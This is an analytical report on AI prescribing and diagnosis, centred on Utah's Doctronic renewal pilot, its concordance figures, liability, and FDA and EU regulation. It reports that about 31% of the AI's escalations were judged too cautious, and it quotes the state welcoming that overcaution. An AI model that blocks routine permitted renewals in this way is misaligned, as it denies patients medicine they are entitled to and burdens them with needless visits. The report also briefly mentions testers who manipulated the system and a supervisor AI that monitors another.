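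The speaker's main advantage was probably that it was available every day. A clinician could have applied the same rules, but few clinics can phone a patient each morning. The trial therefore supports the argument from access more than the claim that AI reasons better than doctors. Sixteen patients are far too few to show how often automatic dosing causes severe low blood sugar. Even if none of them had an episode, the true rate could be as high as 17%.

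### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time, with the consent of the agency that enforces it, to learn whether the rule still makes sense. Its first medical agreement, signed in October 2025, was with Doctronic, which runs an online AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

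The signed terms appear in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which kept the word "draft" in its title. A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
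3. The AI looks up the patient in Surescripts, a US network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or the recommended blood tests. It also checks allergies and interactions with other medicines.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

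The AI is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to a Doctronic doctor if something looks wrong. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

The original list had 192 entries, including vitamin E and the blood thinner apixaban. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that two drugs have since been removed: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills. The pilot excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

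Nitroglycerin, which relieves angina, is on the list. Suppose the woman with chest discomfort had an old prescription for it and asked for more because the pain was coming back. New or more frequent pain can mean unstable angina, even though her request might look routine. The AI should detect this when it asks about her symptoms, and stop the refill. It has to do more than match a label to a record, because a refill request can be the first sign that a patient is getting worse.

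The agreement reduces the doctor's role in three phases.

| Phase | Which cases | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the AI has sent it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The doctor is in the loop in phase one and on the loop in phase two. In phase three, doctors don't see most renewals, although each still carries a doctor's name. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case.

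The office has since changed the requirements for leaving phase one. Each group of medicines now advances separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its trial. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information about the rest, which went to a second doctor. In 97% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate.

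The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and Doctronic arranged video appointments for those patients. Reviewing doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. The state's data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals. The first doctor accepted 66 of these, a second doctor accepted another four, and neither accepted the remaining two. The AI escalated the other 28 requests, of which about 19 needed a doctor's attention and nine did not.

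The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second doctor reviewed only cases the first had questioned. That review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second doctor who also reviewed the 66 accepted renewals might have questioned some of them.

The AI does seem to separate routine requests from doubtful ones. If a "too cautious" escalation means the renewal was fine, the first doctor would have accepted about 74 of the 100 requests, so an AI that recommended every renewal would have matched the doctor about 74% of the time. Doctronic's AI matched in about 85% of cases, counting both renewals and escalations. That is better than approving everything, but much less impressive than 97%.

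Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That might spare some of the nine patients an unnecessary appointment, but it could also approve requests from some of the 19 who needed one. The first five months of results would also come from a version of the system that patients no longer use.

One of Doctronic's own doctors approved every renewal before a pharmacist received it. Co-founder Matt Pavelle described the arrangement as "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work". The results show how often these doctors accepted the AI's recommendations, but they cannot show what would have happened to patients without this review. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

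### Why agreement is not accuracy

Concordance is the share of cases in which a reviewing doctor agrees with the AI, so a case counts as a success even when both are wrong. This could happen often in Utah because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. For example, a man taking apixaban might not mention that he has noticed black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. The AI would recommend a renewal, the doctor would see nothing wrong, and the case would raise the concordance rate.

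Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical board, made a similar point at a meeting in May. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), he warned that the AI's interpretation is only as good as the information it receives, and that patients leave things out, sometimes on purpose. Patients do this with doctors too, but a doctor who knows the patient may notice the gap, while a reviewer who reads only the AI's notes probably won't.

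Automation bias could also raise concordance. A reviewer who sees a recommendation to renew may search less carefully for reasons to refuse, as doctors did in the experiments with planted errors. In a fairer test, doctors would decide from the patient's full record before seeing the AI's answer.

Low concordance does not prove that the AI is wrong either. In about two-thirds of the cases the first doctor questioned, the second doctor agreed with the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The state presents this as good news, and it does suggest that the AI's judgment falls within the normal range. But it also means that doctors often disagree about renewals, so their agreement is a poor measure of whether a renewal is safe.

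The state's other evidence on safety is mildly reassuring. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated each disagreement between its AI and its doctors, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found weaknesses, but the office judged that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. However, doctors were stopping the renewals they thought unsafe, and a patient harmed by an outdated drug may never connect the harm to the renewal.

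### What 250 cases can rule out

Even if 250 renewals in phase one caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2% under the 3/*n* rule given earlier. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would seriously harm 120 people.

Such a high rate is unlikely for drugs that doctors renew every day, but 250 cases are too few to rule it out. If the next 1,000 also passed without harm, the limit would fall to about 0.24%, or roughly one in 400. That rate would still mean a lot of harm in a service intended to handle routine renewals across a state.

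Under the office's original rule, 250 renewals of allergy pills and vitamins could have helped blood thinners advance. The new rule helps prevent this by counting each group of drugs separately. If the office uses the drug list's nine classes as its groups, the pilot will need at least 2,250 reviewed renewals before every class can advance. Within each group, the upper limit on the error rate after 250 renewals without an error is still 1.2%.

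Rare problems would be hardest to spot in phase three. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and the AI handles 10,000, putting about ten patients at risk. A doctor who reviewed a random 5% would see 500 cases and have only about a 39% chance of finding even one dangerous renewal. Reviewing 10% would raise the chance to 63%. Dangerous renewals the doctor missed would have to come to light through complaints, pharmacists or reports of harm.

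### The medical board's call for suspension

In a letter on April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that patients who keep renewing without this review could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and the consumer group Public Citizen later backed it.

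The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal. They also complained that the board had written the letter outside a public meeting. Doctronic's Pavelle told Axios that the company was "participating in the process as designed" (*Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026).

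The board voted unanimously on May 21 to ratify its letter. It also asked to meet with the office about the pilots. The office has since set up a working group with the board, which now comments on new proposals.

The state had a good answer for phase one, when the pilot was probably about as safe as the doctors reviewing its renewals. But the board objected to AI renewing prescriptions without that review, as planned for phases two and three. Doctronic had also offered little evidence about renewals before the pilot started. Its proposal relied on a study its founders co-wrote. Across the study's 500 urgent-care video visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study doesn't show much about whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

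*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, credited the state with meaningful safeguards. It also criticised how little evidence there was before launch and called for independent evaluation and public reporting of results, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe and effective. The ACP argued that agreement between the AI and doctors is not enough to establish safety, and that the renewals that doctors had questioned were a reason to keep doctors involved. It wants studies to check whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly refuses renewals or does worse for some groups of patients.

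The ACP's request is reasonable, but the pilot is one of the few ways to collect such evidence. Its letter does not explain how anyone could show that unreviewed renewals are safe without eventually allowing some. Phase two is a cautious start because a doctor would still look at each renewal soon afterwards. A patient might take a few wrong pills before the doctor noticed, which would matter little with an allergy drug but could be very serious with a blood thinner.

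### Renewing without the patient's full record

The state's most detailed response to its critics concerned medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it does not reliably show whether a patient's kidney function has worsened, whether she is pregnant, or whether a hospital recently told her to stop a drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a full record before each renewal.

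The office pointed out that people often make these decisions with little information too. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. The board had compared the AI with a careful reassessment, which many patients don't get now.

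However, the office conceded that these comparisons have limits. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Past records also matter most in long-term illness, which is the main thing Doctronic's AI deals with.

The office decided not to require full records. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of those who most need another way to get their medicines. Instead, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note the reason if they decline. This keeps the pilot open to people without a doctor, but they are also the most likely to have an undiagnosed problem.

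One of the office's arguments was that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory tests. Yet the same memo proposed requiring current test results before the AI could release apixaban, two other drugs that prevent clots, and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposed these changes:

- The AI must ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of a clot-preventing drug, and any worrying answer must go to a doctor.
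- The AI may not renew short courses of steroids such as prednisone, and long-term users must see a doctor by day 60 and then every three months.
- Doctronic must drop antiarrhythmic drugs such as flecainide, along with its blanket disclaimer of malpractice liability.

These changes are sensible, but the pilot was already four months old when the office proposed them. The original list included flecainide, which can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, even though clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch. The medical and pharmacy boards raised the problem after launch, which supports the medical board's complaint that the state should have consulted it earlier.

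The office weighs these risks against the harm from people not taking their medicines, which researchers have linked to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Pavelle attributes roughly 30% of the problem to obstacles such as running out of refills or being unable to afford the drug. Faster renewals can help with only part of that 30%. The office's three-month update reported no robust evidence of benefit yet, because the office planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. Patients and pharmacists had described some advantages, such as service at any hour and in several languages.

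### Psychiatric drugs, acne and pelvic floor therapy

Utah has since approved several more medical pilots, and the state's slides for the board mention about 40 further proposals. The table compares the three prescribing pilots whose published terms are clearest.

| Company | What the AI may do | Review in the first phase | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | A doctor approves every renewal | The agreement gives no figure |
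| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs | A doctor approves the first 250 requests | More than 98% |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild to moderate acne and start treatment | Two doctors approve every prescription | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |

Legion's AI renews prescriptions for maintenance drugs such as SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce bars it from renewing antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substance. The AI must hand the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Google's co-clinician failed to screen properly for self-harm in its simulated case of depression, so Legion's reviewers should test this safeguard directly.

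Legion must exceed 98% agreement in its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. In the next 1,000, which doctors review afterwards, it must exceed 99%, which allows at most nine. Doctronic would have failed the first test with its 91%, and even with the more generous figure of 97%. The two companies' cases differ, but asthma inhalers and blood pressure pills don't obviously justify a lower standard. A pass mark set in advance would have made it clearer whether Doctronic's first results were good enough.

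Nolla's pilot is the first in Utah to let an AI start a prescription. Adults photograph their faces and answer questions in an app, and the AI chooses from a fixed set of creams and gels. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The AI may not prescribe pills, and it must refuse or escalate any case where the patient has severe acne, is pregnant, or is breastfeeding. These mandatory refusals are the "hard stops" in the table.

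Accounts of how doctors will supervise Nolla differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one doctor approving prescriptions for the first 100 patients, then daily reviews for another 500. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. Nolla can apply to move to the next stage only after hundreds of cases, and doctors would then review its prescriptions weekly. In the last stage, they would audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

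Nolla reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, slightly above the 95% standard. If each of two reviewers independently agreed with the AI 96% of the time, both would agree in about 92% of cases and at least one would agree in 99.8%. Nolla would then meet the standard only if the state counted one reviewer's agreement as enough. The rule on hard stops is harder to satisfy, because one prescription for a pregnant patient could be enough to hold the company back.

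Acne is a good condition for testing AI that acts without a doctor, because a wrong cream usually causes irritation or does nothing, and the patient can stop using it. For the same reason, success with acne would be weak evidence about an AI that diagnoses chest pain, where there are more treatments to choose from and a mistake may be impossible to undo. The state has kept emergencies and unstable patients out of all its pilots.

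August AI and Expect Fitness had not begun their pilots by October 8. August AI's health app will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla's pilot is due to run until October 5, 2027.

Doctronic's original 12 months ended in October 2026. The company could ask for another year, but the office decides on each extension separately, and it is unclear whether Doctronic has received one. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the pilot began, and there is no published evidence that it or any other Utah pilot has since moved beyond its first phase.

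## Who is responsible, and what the law allows

American law is mostly written on the assumption that a licensed person makes each clinical decision. If a decision harms a patient, that person is the obvious one to sue, and federal rules are less strict for software whose advice a clinician can check. Without a doctor, it is less clear whom the patient can sue, and the software usually counts as a medical device under those rules.

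### One mistake under three arrangements

Suppose an AI diagnoses the woman's chest discomfort as indigestion. She takes antacids, and two days later a heart attack permanently damages her heart. To win a malpractice suit in an American state court, she generally has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, did less than a reasonably competent professional would have done, and so caused the injury. State laws differ and courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so this is how the ordinary rules would probably apply.

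If a doctor saw her and agreed with the AI's suggestion of reflux, her claim against the doctor is fairly simple. A competent doctor would have ordered an ECG for someone with her history, and bad advice from software is not an excuse. She could also sue the clinic, because employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence, and she could argue that the clinic chose the tool carelessly. The developer would be harder to sue successfully. She could claim that the software was a defective product or that the developer gave too little warning of its limits, but courts have not always treated software as a product, and the developer would reply that a trained doctor made the decision.

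Now suppose the AI interviewed her but never asked about sweating, and a doctor working remotely approved its note after two minutes. The doctor is liable if a careful reviewer would have noticed the gap. The clinic's conduct matters more here, because she can argue that a workload of 200 cases a day made careful review impossible. Her case against the developer is also stronger, since its AI collected the facts and missed the important one. If the doctor was on the loop and had not yet opened her case, the two sides might dispute whether the doctor owed her a duty at all.

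If no doctor reviewed the case, the patient would sue the company that ran the service, and the developer if that was a different company, and neither could blame a doctor. But the court would have to decide whether to compare the AI with a competent doctor, a nurse on a telephone line or another AI. The patient may also have accepted terms of service that disclaim liability. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, warns that the rules on liability for AI's part in care are not fully settled.

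| Arrangement | Claim against the doctor | Claim against the clinic or service | Claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts the AI's advice | Negligent decision | Employee's negligence, or careless choice of tool | Defective product or poor warnings, but the developer can blame the doctor |
| Doctor supervises from a distance | Careless review | Also a workload too heavy for careful review | Stronger, because the AI gathered the facts |
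| No doctor reviews | None, unless a doctor's name is on the prescription | Negligent service | Defective product, with no doctor to blame |

The doctor risks the most blame in the first arrangement, but also has the most control. The second arrangement is more problematic because the doctor may carry much of the blame for harm he or she had little chance to prevent.

### Blame for following advice and for rejecting it

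When a doctor follows bad advice from an AI, the patient's lawyer asks why he or she trusted a machine. But a doctor can also be sued for disagreeing with the AI. If the AI had recommended an ECG and the doctor had dismissed the recommendation, the woman's lawyer would show it to the jury and ask why the doctor ignored it.

With this patient, both questions are fair, because a competent doctor would have ordered the ECG whatever the software advised. The double bind is worse when the AI recommends something unusual and good doctors might disagree. Courts largely judge doctors by accepted practice, so a doctor who follows unusual advice and is wrong probably faces more legal risk than one who rejects it and does the usual thing. This gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they already think, which would lose them its help when its advice is better than their own judgment. If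 most doctors come to rely on AI, ignoring it could become the riskier choice.

Software also records every alert a doctor overrides, and that record could later become evidence in court, even if the doctor had a good reason. A cautious doctor might order a test just to avoid overriding an alert.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to shift some of this burden to technology companies by making them responsible for the safety and performance of their devices. The groups argue that manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. That is convincing when the software has a hidden fault, but less so when the doctor could see that the patient was grey and sweating. The FDA can impose duties on manufacturers, but whether a doctor was negligent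 is mostly a matter of state law.

### Utah's answer

Utah requires a doctor's name on every prescription in its pilots. This doctor, the prescriber of record, works for the company, and the AI's order reaches the pharmacy under the doctor's licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions, or to self-insure, before they enrol a patient. Patients keep all their usual rights to sue the companies despite the state's waivers, and companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

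Insurance is probably the most useful of these terms, because a start-up may have little money when a patient wins a claim. Self-insurance is weaker, since the company promises to pay from its own funds and might go bankrupt. The office's public summary gives no minimum amount.

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, had criticised the arrangements in a March 2026 commentary in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. She asked who would be accountable for errors when Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. She also warned that patients might miss preventive care, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for check-ups. But she did not want Utah to abandon the pilot, which she wrote deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous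 AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

Utah has since banned broad disclaimers. It has only partly dealt with the lost check-ups, because the visit it requires after a limited number of renewals can be by video, and a doctor can't take a blood sample by video.

### Answering for a case the doctor never saw

If Doctronic's AI issued 10,000 renewals in a month during the pilot's last phase and doctors checked 5% of them, the other 9,500 would carry the name of a doctor who had not seen them.

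This is reasonable if the doctor is named mainly to help patients get compensation. A harmed patient can then pursue a licensed person and an insurer without having to work out which company's software failed. Blaming the doctor personally, or taking away their licence, is much harder to justify when the doctor neither knew about the decision nor could have stopped it.

Utah's office says a doctor approves each refill, either directly or through the protocol that doctors set for the AI. Standing orders already work in a similar way, letting nurses vaccinate people the doctor never meets. If the order is dangerous, the doctor who signed it should answer for it. However, nurses also have licences and answer for their own mistakes. The doctor can also read the whole order before signing it, but can't read through an LLM to find out how it will treat every patient.

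A prescriber of record could therefore fairly be held responsible for approving a drug list that included flecainide, or for ignoring reports of bad renewals. It would be less fair to blame that doctor for one conversation in which the AI misunderstood a patient. Even responsibility for the drug list and the reports makes sense only if the doctor sees the safety data and can shut the system down, which may be difficult for an employee of the company that sells it.

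### When advice becomes a medical device

Utah could relax its rules on licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, as Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains. The state could not waive federal law. States license the people who practise medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software.

A law that Congress passed in 2016 excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised twice in January, lists four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

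1. It does not analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads the woman's symptoms and gives her doctor a differential diagnosis might not be regulated as a medical device. It would be if it read her ECG or predicted her risk of a heart attack in the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that in an emergency the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the advice, and that automation bias gets worse. Software that gives its advice to the woman herself also counts as a device, even if the advice is identical.

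Because of the last two conditions, removing the doctor changes the software's legal status. But the law requires only that the software make independent review possible, whether or not a busy doctor actually does the review. Experiments with planted errors suggest that many doctors would miss a serious mistake.

Under the January revision, the FDA will generally not enforce its device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers previously had to offer a list of options even when only one was sensible, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA's guidance does not explain how the conditions apply to medical chatbots or AI prescription renewals.

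The FDA also chooses not to apply its rules to some low-risk software that counts as a device. Its position on Utah's Doctronic pilot is unclear. Dinsmore reports that the agency declined to comment because the matter fell outside its remit. That is hard to reconcile with guidance that treats software advising patients as a device, and declining to comment is not clearance. Utah insists that its agreements do not affect the FDA's powers.

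### What the FDA is considering next

The FDA went further in August 2026 with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Under the approach it describes, the FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone.

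Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes some of the FDA's examples of risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only gives information. An AI that on its own prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would be less risky than one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice count as less directive, and sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

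DHInsights reports that the paper suggests comparing AI with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". A device that only matched the median doctor would be worse than about half of doctors, but it could still help a patient who has no doctor.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through FDA review, likes this idea because early studies are expensive and test only one version of a model. But patients would be using the device while its maker was still finding errors in it. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

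None of this is policy yet. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal rules could be months or years away. The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

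Sources disagree on whether any generative AI device is in regulated use. MedTech Dive reports that no regulated generative AI device is on the market. Innolitics points to an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. An LLM handles the conversation, but the product's actions follow a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. Both could be right if the product was not yet on sale, or if MedTech Dive did not count a system whose clinical decisions follow fixed rules.

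### A bill to let AI prescribe

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give AI a legal status closer to a doctor's by letting it qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. An AI could prescribe only in states that authorised it, and only if the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology.

David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill in January 2025 and argued that technology could save time and money. Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, called it premature in ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The bill did not specify which drugs or settings it covered, whether a doctor had to review the prescriptions, or who would compensate a patient the AI harmed.

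The bill had no cosponsors by April 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 238*, and Modern Action lists its referral to a House committee as the latest step. A similar bill from 2023 never left committee. This one will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### A government-funded AI for heart disease

The federal Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding an AI that would go through the usual FDA process. The four-year, $62.7 million programme is called ADVOCATE. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist in charge, chose to focus on heart failure partly because a device needs a defined use. "The FDA cannot authorize an AI doctor," he said in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, but it can authorise a technology that improves outcomes for a particular group of patients.

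ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) sets out a plan for doctors to prescribe an AI to patients with heart failure or a past heart attack, so the woman with chest discomfort could eventually use it. The AI would read her records and data from wearable devices, and change her existing prescriptions without asking a doctor each time. It would call the clinical team when needed. A second AI would monitor the first and could step in.

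Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are building the patient's AI. Stanford is building the supervisor, which filters out unusual outputs, checks them against rules and sends the doubtful ones to a more thorough auditing agent. ARPA-H requires an application to the FDA within 24 months of the contracts, which puts the deadline in 2028. Large studies would compare the AI with usual care, and a Johns Hopkins laboratory would evaluate the results independently.

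The AMA's John Whyte objects that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety". His worry is reasonable, since a wrong dose could put a patient in hospital. But nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, so for many patients the alternative is long gaps between appointments.

Under the plan, the health system controls the AI and decides which tasks it may do, so the health system would be a natural defendant if the AI harmed someone. FDA review could affect claims against the developer. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocks many state lawsuits over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Most devices go through lighter reviews, which give their makers less protection.

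### Who pays when no clinician is present

Clinics may keep a doctor involved simply to get paid. One exception is AI screening for diabetic eye disease, whose billing code does not require a doctor to interpret the result, according to Shumaker's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, set a national price of about $45 for the test in 2022. The usual pricing formula did not work well because it counts costs such as staff time and equipment, while the main cost of this test was the software's analysis.

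A single test is easier to price than a month of advice from an AI that is available all day and costs little to run. If Medicare paid for every conversation, companies would have a reason to generate more of them. CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, admitted that payment "has not kept pace with technology-enabled care" when it announced a ten-year experiment called ACCESS. It is due to start in July 2026 and will make regular payments for managing chronic conditions, with the full amount paid only if patients reach health targets.

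Even ACCESS requires each organisation to appoint a physician clinical director who is responsible for clinical oversight, according to McDermott+'s *ACCESS + TEMPO*. That may be a fairer job than prescriber of record, because the director answers for how the whole service runs and does not have to sign thousands of unseen decisions. Medicare has also asked for views on how technology use in primary care should affect payment, according to Epstein Becker Green's *When AI Becomes Part of Medicine*.

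Cheap services can avoid insurers. Doctronic charged $4 for a prescription renewal when the pilot began. Avoiding insurers works for a repeat prescription, but a patient with heart failure also needs blood tests and sometimes hospital care.

### Europe's rules on oversight and devices

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a device that an outside body must assess before it goes on sale, even if a doctor can check its advice. The requirements get stricter as the possible harm increases. A program that gives the woman's doctor a differential diagnosis would therefore need assessment in Paris but might not in Boston.

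The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes AI in devices that need this outside assessment. Makers must design the AI so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act does not require a doctor to approve each decision, so a doctor on the loop could be enough. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

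The woman might also find it easier to sue the developer in Europe. A new EU directive makes clear that software is a product, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. She would have to show that the software was defective and caused her injury, but not that its maker was careless. If the technology made a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume one.

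EU data protection law gives people some protection from important decisions that a computer makes alone. One exception is when the person explicitly consents, but even then they can ask for a human to step in.

### A patient's right to human review

European rules depend on authorities that can inspect AI systems, and many countries have no such authority. Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that AI already makes diagnostic decisions in sub-Saharan Africa, and that patients are not told and have no way to challenge the result. They describe software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, AI screening for tuberculosis and diabetic eye disease in Zambia, and chatbots in Ghana that advise people whether to seek care. The Tanzanian software is meant for places without a radiologist.

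Brown and Yamoah propose three minimum requirements. Patients should learn, in plain words and their own language, that a computer has analysed their data. A patient or clinician should be able to have a person review the result before anyone acts on it. Patients should also get an explanation they can understand. Brown and Yamoah want hospitals to insist on these requirements before buying a system, since that does not require a new law.

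Their evidence is limited to published studies and policy documents. They did not interview patients, so some clinics may tell people more than those sources show. They present the principles as ideas to test. Still, telling a patient that an AI read the X-ray takes a health worker only a sentence, and a patient who doesn't know has no reason to ask for a second reading.

Human review is harder to provide where doctors are scarce. If a clinic in rural Tanzania had to wait a week for a radiologist, some patients might not come back. Remote review could help, and so could limiting review to patients who ask for it. Doctronic's patients in Utah can ask for a doctor at any point without giving a reason, but Doctronic has doctors on staff to take those requests.

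Waiting for patients to ask would also miss some of the worst mistakes. If the software wrongly flags someone for tuberculosis, further tests will probably correct the error, but a patient it wrongly clears goes home relieved and may infect other people before anyone looks again. To catch these missed cases, a clinic would have to check a sample of the negative results itself and tell patients to return if their cough doesn't go away.
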